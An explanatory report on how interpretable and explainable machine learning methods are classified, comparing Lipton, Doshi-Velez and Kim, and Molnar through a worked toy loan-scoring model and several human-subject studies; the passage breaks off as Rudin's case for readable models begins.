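# How interpretable and explainable machine learning methods are classified: model class, scale, model agnosticism and actionability

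## Models, predictions and explanations

Interpretable machine learning, which many researchers call explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is the study of how people can understand what a machine learning model does and why it makes its predictions. It grew out of statistics, where researchers kept their models simple so that they could see, for example, the effect of drinking on heart disease. Machine learning researchers prioritized prediction and produced more complicated models. Interpretability became an active field of its own only around 2015, according to the introduction to Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers have since published so many methods that they need a way to classify them.

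### From past loans to a model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay their loans. The lender collects records of past loans, each containing features, which are measured facts such as income and debt, and the outcome, repaid or not. A training algorithm then searches a family of formulas for the one whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes. The numbers it adjusts during the search are the formula's parameters, or weights. The result of training is a model, a fixed function that turns a new applicant's features into a prediction.

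*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model in much the same way. The paper notes that Newton's law of gravity is therefore a model too, with a constant that physicists fitted to measurements, and that it differs from a neural network in size and form rather than in kind. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) points out that "model" can mean the training algorithm, the finished function or the whole family of functions, and settles on the family. Below, "model class" means the family and "model" means the one function that training produces.

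Let the lender's model be this one, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.05 × years of credit history − 1

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years of credit history.

| Term | Applicant's value | Calculation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 0.04 × 40 | +1.6 |
| Debt | 20 | −0.05 × 20 | −1.0 |
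| Years of history | 2 | 0.05 × 2 | +0.1 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Score | | | −0.3 |

The score is −0.3, so the lender refuses. This is a toy model, but logistic regression, which is used for real credit models, also relies on a weighted sum of features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

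*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) notes that the US regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Which reason is principal can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Debt is the only feature that lowers the refused applicant's score, and it lowers it by a full point, so it looks like the principal reason. But the lender approves another person with the same income, a debt of 15 and 12 years of history, whose score is 0.45. That score is 0.75 points higher than the refused applicant's, with 0.25 points due to the difference in debt and 0.5 to the difference in history. On that comparison, the main reason is the short history. Both answers follow correctly from the same three weights, so even a fully transparent model leaves some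 choice about what to tell the applicant.

### Black boxes, and why anyone wants an explanation

Most models in use are much harder to understand. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow, as Molnar observes in *Methods Overview*, a later chapter of the same book. People call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for proprietary functions, which outsiders can't see. Even a simple model can be a black box in the second sense. If the lender keeps its three weights secret, applicants can't see how the model works, although the lender's staff can calculate its predictions with basic arithmetic.

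Good predictions are not enough, in part because a model can make them for bad reasons. Molnar's *Introduction* mentions an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs, and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered the score on the test data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed both.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that some systems, such as postal-code sorting, need no explanation because errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. In their view, explanations are needed when the people who set up the problem could not specify everything they cared about. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness fully enough to include it in the training objective.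 An explanation then gives people a chance to notice what the objective left out.

An explanation here is an account of a prediction or a model that a person can understand. It can be wrong in a way that is hard to detect. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a tool that uses only age and criminal history. Such an imitation agrees with the original on most people but misdescribes the calculation. It lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects what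 the model computes.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

"Interpretable" and "explainable" have no agreed meaning in the field, and many authors treat them as synonyms. Molnar did so openly in the chapter *Interpretability* of an earlier edition of his book, reserving only the noun "explanation" for accounts of single predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present itself in terms that a person understands, which leaves little distinction between the two terms.

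Others separate the two terms, and Rudin makes the best-known case for doing so. She calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that people can understand it, whereas "explainable" machine learning builds a second model afterwards to account for a black box. She argues that an interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own calculation, while a second model can misrepresent the black box, as ProPublica's imitation did. If one word covers both, readers can't tell whether that risk applies. Leblanc keeps Rudin's distinction but not her preference, and argues that the two approaches complement each other. For example, the lender's three weights do not show which past loans most influenced them.

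Some authors draw the line almost the other way round. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the American standards agency NIST is now revising, gives "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Broniatowski's report, also for NIST, illustrates that version with a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. Gambhir and colleagues offer physicists a different distinction, in which interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns whether its contents map onto known science.

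There is little sign of convergence. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a single framework for describing all explanation methods, still finds no consensus in the literature. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers said that the terms were interchangeable, and the other 8 did not. The sample is tiny, but its split roughly matches the one in the literature.

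From here on, this report uses "interpretable" as Rudin does, for a model that people can read directly. It uses "explanation" more broadly than she does, for any account of a prediction or a model, whether someone reads it off the weights or obtains it by a separate method. The meaning of "explainable" is too unsettled to base an argument on, so the word appears only in descriptions of what others have written.

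### By design or post hoc

The distinction that Rudin wants survives under plainer names. A model is interpretable by design, or intrinsically interpretable, if its makers restricted its form during training so that people could read it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this down as an optimisation problem. Ordinary training picks the function with the smallest average error on the data. Their version picks, from a chosen family, the function that minimises

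average error + C × interpretability penalty

subject to any hard constraints on its form. The penalty might count the features that the function uses, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the makers would give up to remove one. A hard constraint for the lender could be that the score must never fall as income rises. Rudin and colleagues add that the right penalty depends on the domain. Few features make a credit model easier to read, but nobody would find an image classifier clearer for using only a handful of pixels.

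Analysts apply post hoc methods after training, without changing the model. Permutation feature importance is a simple example. To see how much the model depends on debt, an analyst shuffles the debt figures among the past applicants, runs the model again and measures how much the error grows. A large increase means that the model's accuracy depended heavily on debt.

"By design" describes a model and "post hoc" describes a method, so both terms can apply to the same case. As Molnar notes in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from the earlier edition, an analyst can compute permutation importance for a decision tree small enough to read unaided. The lender could also compute it for its three-weight model, and might learn something, because the weights alone do not show how much debt varies among applicants.

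### Four questions for the lender

This report classifies methods by four properties. Model class is the family of formulas a model belongs to, such as weighted sums, decision trees or neural networks, and it affects whether people can read the model directly. Scale is how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, from a single prediction (local) to all of them (global). A method is model-agnostic if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it uses the internals of a particular class. Actionability is how far an explanation lets a given person act towards a goal.

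Almost anyone can read the lender's model, which is a weighted sum of three features. A weighted sum of three hundred features would belong to the same model class, but it is less clear what a loan officer would learn from looking at it.

Explanations also differ in scale. The table of contributions above explains one refusal, while the formula covers every applicant. Moving between the two is trivial for this model because each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.05 points, whoever owes it. In most other model classes, a feature's effect can change from person to person.

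Someone with the model's weights can explain the refusal by multiplying each weight by the applicant's matching figure. Someone without them could still investigate it by submitting made-up applications, changing one figure at a time, and seeing how the answers change. How much that person could learn depends partly on whether the lender returns the score or only a yes or no.

Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who would act on it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make this point about research on neural networks in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, where a developer, a clinician and a policymaker can each do different things with the same finding. In the loan example, the refused applicant would be approved with a debt of 14,000 instead of 20,000, other things equal. The applicant can act on this only if they can pay off 6,000. The lender's developers cannot use it to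 improve the model, but they might well act on evidence that the weight on credit history excludes young people who would have repaid.

### What a classification is for

The most immediate use of classifying methods is choosing one. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor diagnosing one patient, who wants different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. In the lender's case, knowing that a ranking of features is global is enough to rule it out, because even a well-computed ranking of their importance across all applicants does not give the principal reasons for refusing this one.

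Interpretable models are hard to compare when they are simple in different ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples that the model matches new cases against. Both are "sparse", but counting their parts does not show which one people understand better. Classifying the methods does not show this either, but it can stop people from treating two methods as rivals when one explains single predictions and the other summarises the whole model.

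Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". "Our credit model is interpretable" is such a claim. It would be testable if it specified, for example, that a loan officer can work out any applicant's score by hand in a minute.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification from September 2025, also classifies explainability methods. Its chapter on their properties has headings for the expertise of the audience, the scope of the information, the generality of the method and the access to the model that it requires. These are close to the four properties above. Zhong points out a limit of such labels, which is that a method combining several techniques can carry several labels at once. An analyst might calculate how much each feature contributed to the refusal, then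 use those numbers to guide a search for the change that would reverse it. The labels for both techniques fit the result, but neither shows that the search relied on the contributions, so an error in the contributions could have misdirected the search.

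## What Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Molnar each classify

The four properties draw on work by Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Molnar, who set out to classify different things. Lipton asked why people want interpretability and which properties of a model might provide it. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how researchers should test interpretability and what different tasks require of an explanation. Molnar needed a way to organize the methods in a handbook. All of them use the word "local", but Lipton uses it for one type of post hoc explanation, Doshi-Velez and Kim for a need that some tasks have, and Molnar for a property of a method.

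### Lipton's reasons and properties

Lipton posted his paper in 2016 and published a revised version in 2018. He argues that researchers normally score a model using only its predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. He found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

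Trust is the least clear of them. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, a good test score already provides it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they would err too, but they still need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy.

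Causality is the hope that associations in a model will suggest causes, which scientists can then test. Transferability is the hope that the model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The data showed this pattern because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would give asthma patients less care, and the prediction would stop being true.

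Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works. On fairness, Lipton notes that high accuracy gives little assurance that a tool for predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race.

He then sorts what researchers offer to meet these wants. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he considers it for the whole model, for its parts and for its training algorithm. Post hoc explanation covers other information that people can extract from a trained model, and he lists four common types:

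- **Text.** A second model produces a verbal account. In one system, researchers trained it to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its account can sound plausible without describing how the game-playing program chose its moves.
- **Visualisation.** Researchers draw what a model has learned. One group altered images to strengthen the response of chosen parts of a classifier, and dog faces appeared in them, probably because so many of its training images showed animals.
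- **Local explanation.** A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels of one image whose change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- **Example.** The explanation consists of cases that the model treats as similar, such as earlier tumours that resemble the present one.

Lipton's post hoc types overlap. A saliency map is both a visualisation and a local explanation, because the first term describes an explanation's form and the second describes how much it covers. In the 2018 version, Lipton acknowledges that his account of text explanations covers only their form, not what would make one correct. He also doesn't match the post hoc types to the five things he says people want from interpretability. He asks anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to specify an objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

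### Why an incomplete problem calls for an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of their paper, give the argument behind their view of when people need explanations. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They also want it to be safe and fair, for example.
2. They cannot always state these wants completely. Nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, or every way in which a credit model might discriminate.
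3. Developers cannot train a model for, or test it against, a requirement that nobody has fully stated.
4. An explanation shows people something of how the system reaches its outputs, so they can judge its reasoning by standards that they could not state in advance.
5. People therefore need explanations when the statement of the problem is incomplete.

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems that have proved themselves in long use, including some in dangerous applications such as aircraft collision avoidance, so in their view high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability.

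Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which people can measure and reason about formally. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position that combines several readings. For the lender, an equivalent would be an estimated repayment rate. If 400 of 500 past borrowers repaid, the rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and more records would shrink that margin. But more records would not settle whether it is fair to count a short credit history against a 22-year-old, because that gap is in the question the lender gave the algorithm.

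Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several kinds of incompleteness besides safety and ethics. A scientist wants knowledge, which nobody knows how to write as a training objective. Developers may optimize a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Sometimes people can fully specify two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, but still not know how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

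Lipton similarly says that people ask for interpretability when the training objective does not match the real costs of using the model. He adds that better objectives and metrics could close some of these gaps, which makes the second step less certain. For example, a lender that could write its idea of fairness as a formula could train for it directly. The fourth step is more open to doubt because it depends on facts about people. An explanation helps only if it is faithful and its reader notices the fault, and the argument gives no evidence that readers do. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one way to make such gaps visible, and most of their paper is about how to test whether explanations work.

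### Factors offered as hypotheses

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into those where people do real tasks, those where people do simplified tasks, and those that involve no people. They also propose four properties of a task that might make one explanation suit it better than another.

The first is whether the task calls for global understanding, as when searching for bias, or local understanding, as when justifying one refusal. The second is the area and severity of the incompleteness, meaning which part of the problem people failed to specify and how badly. Someone checking a fixed list of dangerous road scenarios needs a different explanation from someone who is merely curious about self-driving cars. The third is the time available, which may be seconds for a nurse at a bedside or days for a scientist. The last is the user's expertise, which affects how they group information and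 how much detail they will accept. Experts may prefer a larger model if it confirms facts they know.

The factors on the side of the method concern what they call cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation:

- **Form:** whether the units are raw features, derived concepts such as "neurological disorder", or prototypes.
- **Number:** how many units there are, bearing in mind that one prototype can hold far more information than one feature.
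- **Structure:** whether rules or hierarchies organise the units, so that a person has less to process at once.
- **Interaction:** whether the units combine in a linear way, or at least a monotone one, where raising an input never reverses the direction of its effect.
- **Uncertainty:** how well people understand any probabilities in the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered both lists as hypotheses and called them non-exhaustive. They wanted researchers to test each factor in experiments with people, and Doshi-Velez later joined two such projects.

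Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested factors of the method. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a changed input would alter its correctness. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in both domains and on all three tasks, which supports the idea that some kinds of complexity matter more than others. However, the study tested only rule sets, and by then the meaning of "chunk" had narrowed from any basic unit to a newly defined concept, so most of the original list remained untested.

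In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to predict which explanations would help with different tasks, then checked the predictions with real people. Faithfulness mattered for detecting a forbidden feature and for predicting the model's output. For "what if" questions, the important property was robustness, which roughly means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The benefit of keeping an explanation short depended on how much mental effort the user could spend, which fits the hypothesis about time. All the explanations were feature attributions, numbers measuring how much each feature contributed, so the study does not show whether the same pattern holds for rules or examples.

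### Molnar's criteria and the tree that replaced them

Molnar sorts the methods themselves. In the earlier editions, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* gives four criteria. Three are familiar from the previous section: intrinsic or post hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. The other is the type of result that a method returns, of which there are five:

| Type of result | Example |
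|---|---|
| Summary number for each feature | A feature's importance |
| Picture of a feature's effect | A curve of the average prediction as income rises |
| Model internals | The weights of a linear model |
| Data point | A changed application that the lender would approve |
| Interpretable model | A small decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network |

The types can overlap. Molnar notes, for example, that a linear model's weights are both model internals and summary numbers. The criteria also constrain one another. By his definitions, reading an intrinsically interpretable model is always model-specific, and model-agnostic methods are always post hoc.

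Researchers still use most of this scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods for analysing tissue images by stage, type and scope, which are Molnar's criteria without the type of result. The paper calls these axes independent, but they are not fully independent under Molnar's definitions. It also reports that most methods in the field are post hoc, model-specific and local, so even among the combinations that the definitions allow, some have many more methods than others.

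Molnar himself changed the scheme. In the third edition, which he announced in March 2025 in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, the chapter *Methods Overview* replaces the criteria with a tree:

- Interpretable by design
- Post hoc
  - Model-specific
  - Model-agnostic
    - Local
    - Global

The tree has no branch for the type of result and divides only model-agnostic methods into local and global. This suits a book that concentrates on model-agnostic methods, but it loses information about the others. For example, the "model-specific" category now includes both saliency maps, which each explain one prediction, and pictures of what a neuron responds to, which describe part of the network in general.

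The same chapter ends with a warning that the categories are not sharply separated, which the lender's model can illustrate. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 15 and 10 years of history, which gives a score of 0.55. The refused applicant has 40, 20 and 2, which gives −0.3. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives −0.2 for income, −0.25 for debt and −0.4 for history, which add up to the −0.85 difference between the scores. Anyone can calculate these numbers from the model's weights because the model is interpretable by design. The numbers are also the applicant's Shapley values, which come from a method of dividing a prediction among the features. Researchers usually class that method as post hoc and model-agnostic. The explanation is the same either way, so the labels here describe how someone obtained it.

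Molnar gives other examples that are hard to classify. Analysts don't usually regard a large collection of decision trees as interpretable, but if each tree makes only one split, their sum behaves much like a model with a separate curve for each feature. Even logistic regression needs some calculation after training before its weights can be interpreted in terms of probabilities. Molnar advises readers to accept that the distinction is fuzzy and to mix approaches.

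### The texts side by side

| Property | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Molnar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model class | Transparency, which no model class guarantees | No axis; the form, number and structure of chunks apply to any explanation | Intrinsic or post hoc; later the first split of the tree |
| Scale | "Local" is one of four post hoc types | Global or local is a need of the task | Local or global is a criterion; later it divides only model-agnostic methods |
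| Model-agnosticism | No axis | No axis | A criterion, later a branch |
| Actionability | No axis; contestability in 2016 | No axis; "usable methods" | No axis; the word appears in examples |

The gaps in the middle column are partly deliberate. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted tests on simplified tasks to measure only the quality of an explanation, regardless of whether it was the model itself or a later account of a black box. Molnar's tree begins with that distinction.

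### Where actionability comes in

None of these authors makes actionability a category, though all of them discuss related ideas. In 2016 Lipton discussed European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions. To be useful for this, an explanation would have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and offer a way to change the decision if they were. He complained that published interpretability research hardly addressed this. The 2018 version omits both the discussion and the complaint, but near the beginning Lipton describes a refused loan applicant who might want to strengthen the next application or contest a false premise.

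Correcting a record and paying off debt require different information. If the lender has recorded a debt of 20,000 and the applicant really owes 12,000, correcting the record raises the score from −0.3 to 0.1 and reverses the refusal. To correct it, the applicant needs to know which figure the lender used. An applicant whose record is accurate needs to know how much debt to pay off.

Doshi-Velez and Kim mention "usable methods", which give users information that helps them accomplish a task, such as a knob for adjusting the lighting of an image. They list usability with fairness, privacy and trust among the qualities that interpretability can help people check. Usability is a goal for the whole system, so it does not distinguish one explanation from another. Molnar reused the list in *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of his book, but left out usability.

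The word itself appears in that edition's chapter on counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the prediction to change. Dandl and Molnar describe a landlord who learns that her flat would bring in more rent if it were 15 square metres larger, which they call "non-actionable knowledge". Yet their search method doesn't require that the person be able to make the change. It looks for an input that gets the wanted prediction, stays close to the original, changes few features and has plausible values. They report its ten best results for a 58-year-old woman whom a model rated a poor credit risk. Seven would require her to be 1 to 30 years younger, and four of those would also require her to be a man. She can't act on those seven results, but an auditor can use them to identify the model's bias.

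The third edition comes closer with a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, which sorts purposes into improving a model, justifying it and discovering insights. Molnar distinguishes between people who build a system, people who act on its outputs, people affected by its decisions and people who audit it. He uses "recourse" for the justification that a refused applicant needs to contest the refusal, whereas in this report it means a feasible change that would lead to a different decision. He also admits that researchers who propose methods rarely say what goals the methods serve, and that he had not written about goals before this edition.

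Lipton and Molnar also see a danger in explanations that people can act on. Molnar's *Importance of Interpretability* describes an applicant who learns that having more than two credit cards lowers the score, gives one up, and gets a new one once the loan comes through. This raises the score without improving the chance of repayment. Lipton makes the same point about American credit scores. In 2016 he wrote that such strategies do not fundamentally change a person's ability to repay, but in 2018 he wrote that they may, which would make the applicant a better risk for the lender rather than someone who has gamed the model.

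*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to put foundations before new methods, still lists lack of actionability as an open problem. It argues that most explanation methods do not specify what their user should control. For example, a ranking that puts debt first does not show the refused applicant that paying off 6,000 would be enough.

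## Model class: which models people can read directly

Lipton doubted the common belief in the field that people can read linear models and decision trees but not neural networks. His reason was that "read" can mean several things, and a model can be transparent at one of his levels but not at another.

### Three levels of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects people to disagree by a few orders of magnitude at most, because human capacity is limited. Models, by comparison, range from a handful of parameters to many billions.

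Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency means that people can prove how the training algorithm will behave, for instance that it will settle on a single best solution even for unseen data.

The lender's model passes at every level. A prediction takes three multiplications and three additions, each weight has a plain meaning, and standard training finds one best set of weights unless some feature exactly duplicates a combination of the others. Larger or more complicated models do less well:

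| Model | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's three weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 500 features | Barely: about 1,000 steps per prediction | Yes, if each feature has a plain meaning | Yes |
| Decision tree of depth 20 | Yes for one prediction, no for the whole tree | Yes, if each feature has a plain meaning | Partly: the usual algorithm offers no guarantee of finding the best tree |
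| Neural network with 3 inputs and 3 hidden units | Yes: 12 multiplications | No: the hidden units have no obvious meaning | No: different random starts can produce different networks |

At five seconds a step, a loan officer would need 83 minutes per applicant to work through the 500-feature model. The tree needs at most 20 comparisons for one applicant, but it can have 2²⁰ leaves (end points), more than a million. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. In the small network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Anyone with a calculator can do this arithmetic, so the difficulty in reading this network lies in understanding what its parts mean.

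In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used these levels to sort the methods in a large benchmark. They classed trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods as algorithmically transparent. Lipton applied that last term to the learning algorithm, but they used it to mean that people can inspect the calculation from input to output. By that definition, a neural network with published weights would seem to qualify too.

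Molnar grades models differently in *Methods Overview*, by whether people can interpret the entire model, parts of it, or its predictions. In his view, only the simplest models, such as very sparse linear models and very short trees, are entirely interpretable, "if at all". People can interpret the 500-feature model in parts, one weight at a time, and any single prediction of the deep tree by listing the conditions along its path. A nearest-neighbour image classifier gives each new image the most common label among the most similar stored images, so those images fully explain the prediction even though the model has no formula to read.

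### Size, features and signs

Lipton's objection about size follows from the table. He concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Tree ensembles, which add up or average the predictions of many trees, are a common example. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that an ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 amounts to 32,000 rules. Each rule has the same form as a rule from a readable tree, but there are too many for a person to read. The paper quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave random forests, a common type of ensemble, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

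Another objection is that linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to predict as well as neural networks, which usually work on raw or lightly processed data. In a clinical example from Lipton's research, linear models approached a neural network's accuracy only with such features. If the lender replaced "debt" with the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages, the model would still be a short weighted sum, but its weights would mean little to a loan officer. Engineered features can still be easy to understand. FICO's credit models, for instance, use indicators of whether an applicant's debt ratio or number of late payments falls within a given range.

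Even a weight on a plain feature can mislead. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how:

| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
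| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +1.2 percentage points, because older people catch flu more often and are more likely to get the vaccine. If the model also includes age group, the weight becomes −6 points, the average of the differences within the two age groups. Both weights are correct for their models, but a reader who sees only the +1.2, without knowing what else is in the model, could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

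### How makers restrict a model's form

Developers can keep a model small by adding a penalty for complexity to the training objective, as in the formula from Rudin and colleagues. The lasso, a widely used method of this kind for linear models, penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, the lasso kept fewer features than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy.

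The usual algorithm for decision trees is greedy. It makes the split that helps most at the moment, then repeats the process within each branch, and never goes back to see whether a different start would have given a smaller tree. Optimal sparse tree methods instead search for the tree that minimises

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the error rate by more than one percentage point to earn its place. Billa and colleagues found that one such method produced much sparser trees than the greedy algorithm and was only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

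A rule list is a chain of if-then rules. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on rearrests:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

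The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. This is simple, but the reader can't understand any rule after the first on its own, because it covers only the people whom the earlier rules missed.

Additive models loosen the linear form without abandoning it. Each weight gives way to a curve:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years of credit history)

The income curve might climb steeply up to 50,000 and then flatten. To explain a decision, a loan officer reads one height off each curve and adds them up. A purely additive model cannot represent interactions between features, so a given debt must lower the score by the same amount whether the applicant earns 20,000 or 200,000. Explainable boosting machines, a popular type of additive model, can include a few terms that combine two features, which makes them somewhat harder to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability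 with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

### Can people simulate these models?

All these forms look readable to the researchers who design them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this impression for linear models in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. In each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so almost any difference in behaviour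 had to come from how they presented the model.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, although this finding came from an unplanned analysis. The models belonged to the same class and were almost equally accurate, yet with six more features, seeing the weights made guesses worse instead of better.

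Participants also had to price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people with a black box did. In a later experiment in the series, the difference almost vanished when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the people who saw the weights had too much to look at.

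*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared model classes directly. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and reported trying their best. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on artificial data with two to five features. The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other models as worksheets with a blank for every step of the arithmetic. Participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then its answer after a small change to that input.

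| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The ranking agrees with the common belief, but the scores are low for models that people supposedly can read. Guessing would get half the answers right, so if everyone who could not work out the answer for the original input guessed, about 54 per cent of participants really simulated the tree, 27 per cent the logistic regression and 20 per cent the network. The difference between logistic regression and the network on that task was not statistically significant. On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the network.

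Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each prediction. People took longer when a prediction needed more operations, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Every network needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't show whether people struggled with networks because of the model class or because the calculations were long.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that the better form depends on the data. Their 340 participants predicted a neural network's classifications of mushrooms or wines using either a decision tree of depth 2 or 3 or a linear model with three or six weights. On mushrooms, people looking at a tree were right 79 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for people looking at weights. On wine, weights were easier to remember. Once the explanation was out of sight, people who had learned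 from weights scored 72 per cent, against 64 per cent for those who had learned from trees. When participants had to change one property of a wine to reverse its classification, they succeeded 44 per cent of the time with weights and 27 per cent with trees.

Using six weights instead of three made no significant difference in this study, whereas going from two to eight did in the apartment study. The trees and weights were imitations that agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases, so some failures may be due to imperfect imitation. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded another 300 people who failed a basic comprehension test, which suggests that a good part of the public would do worse than these figures.

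### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her five supporting premises are not equally strong.

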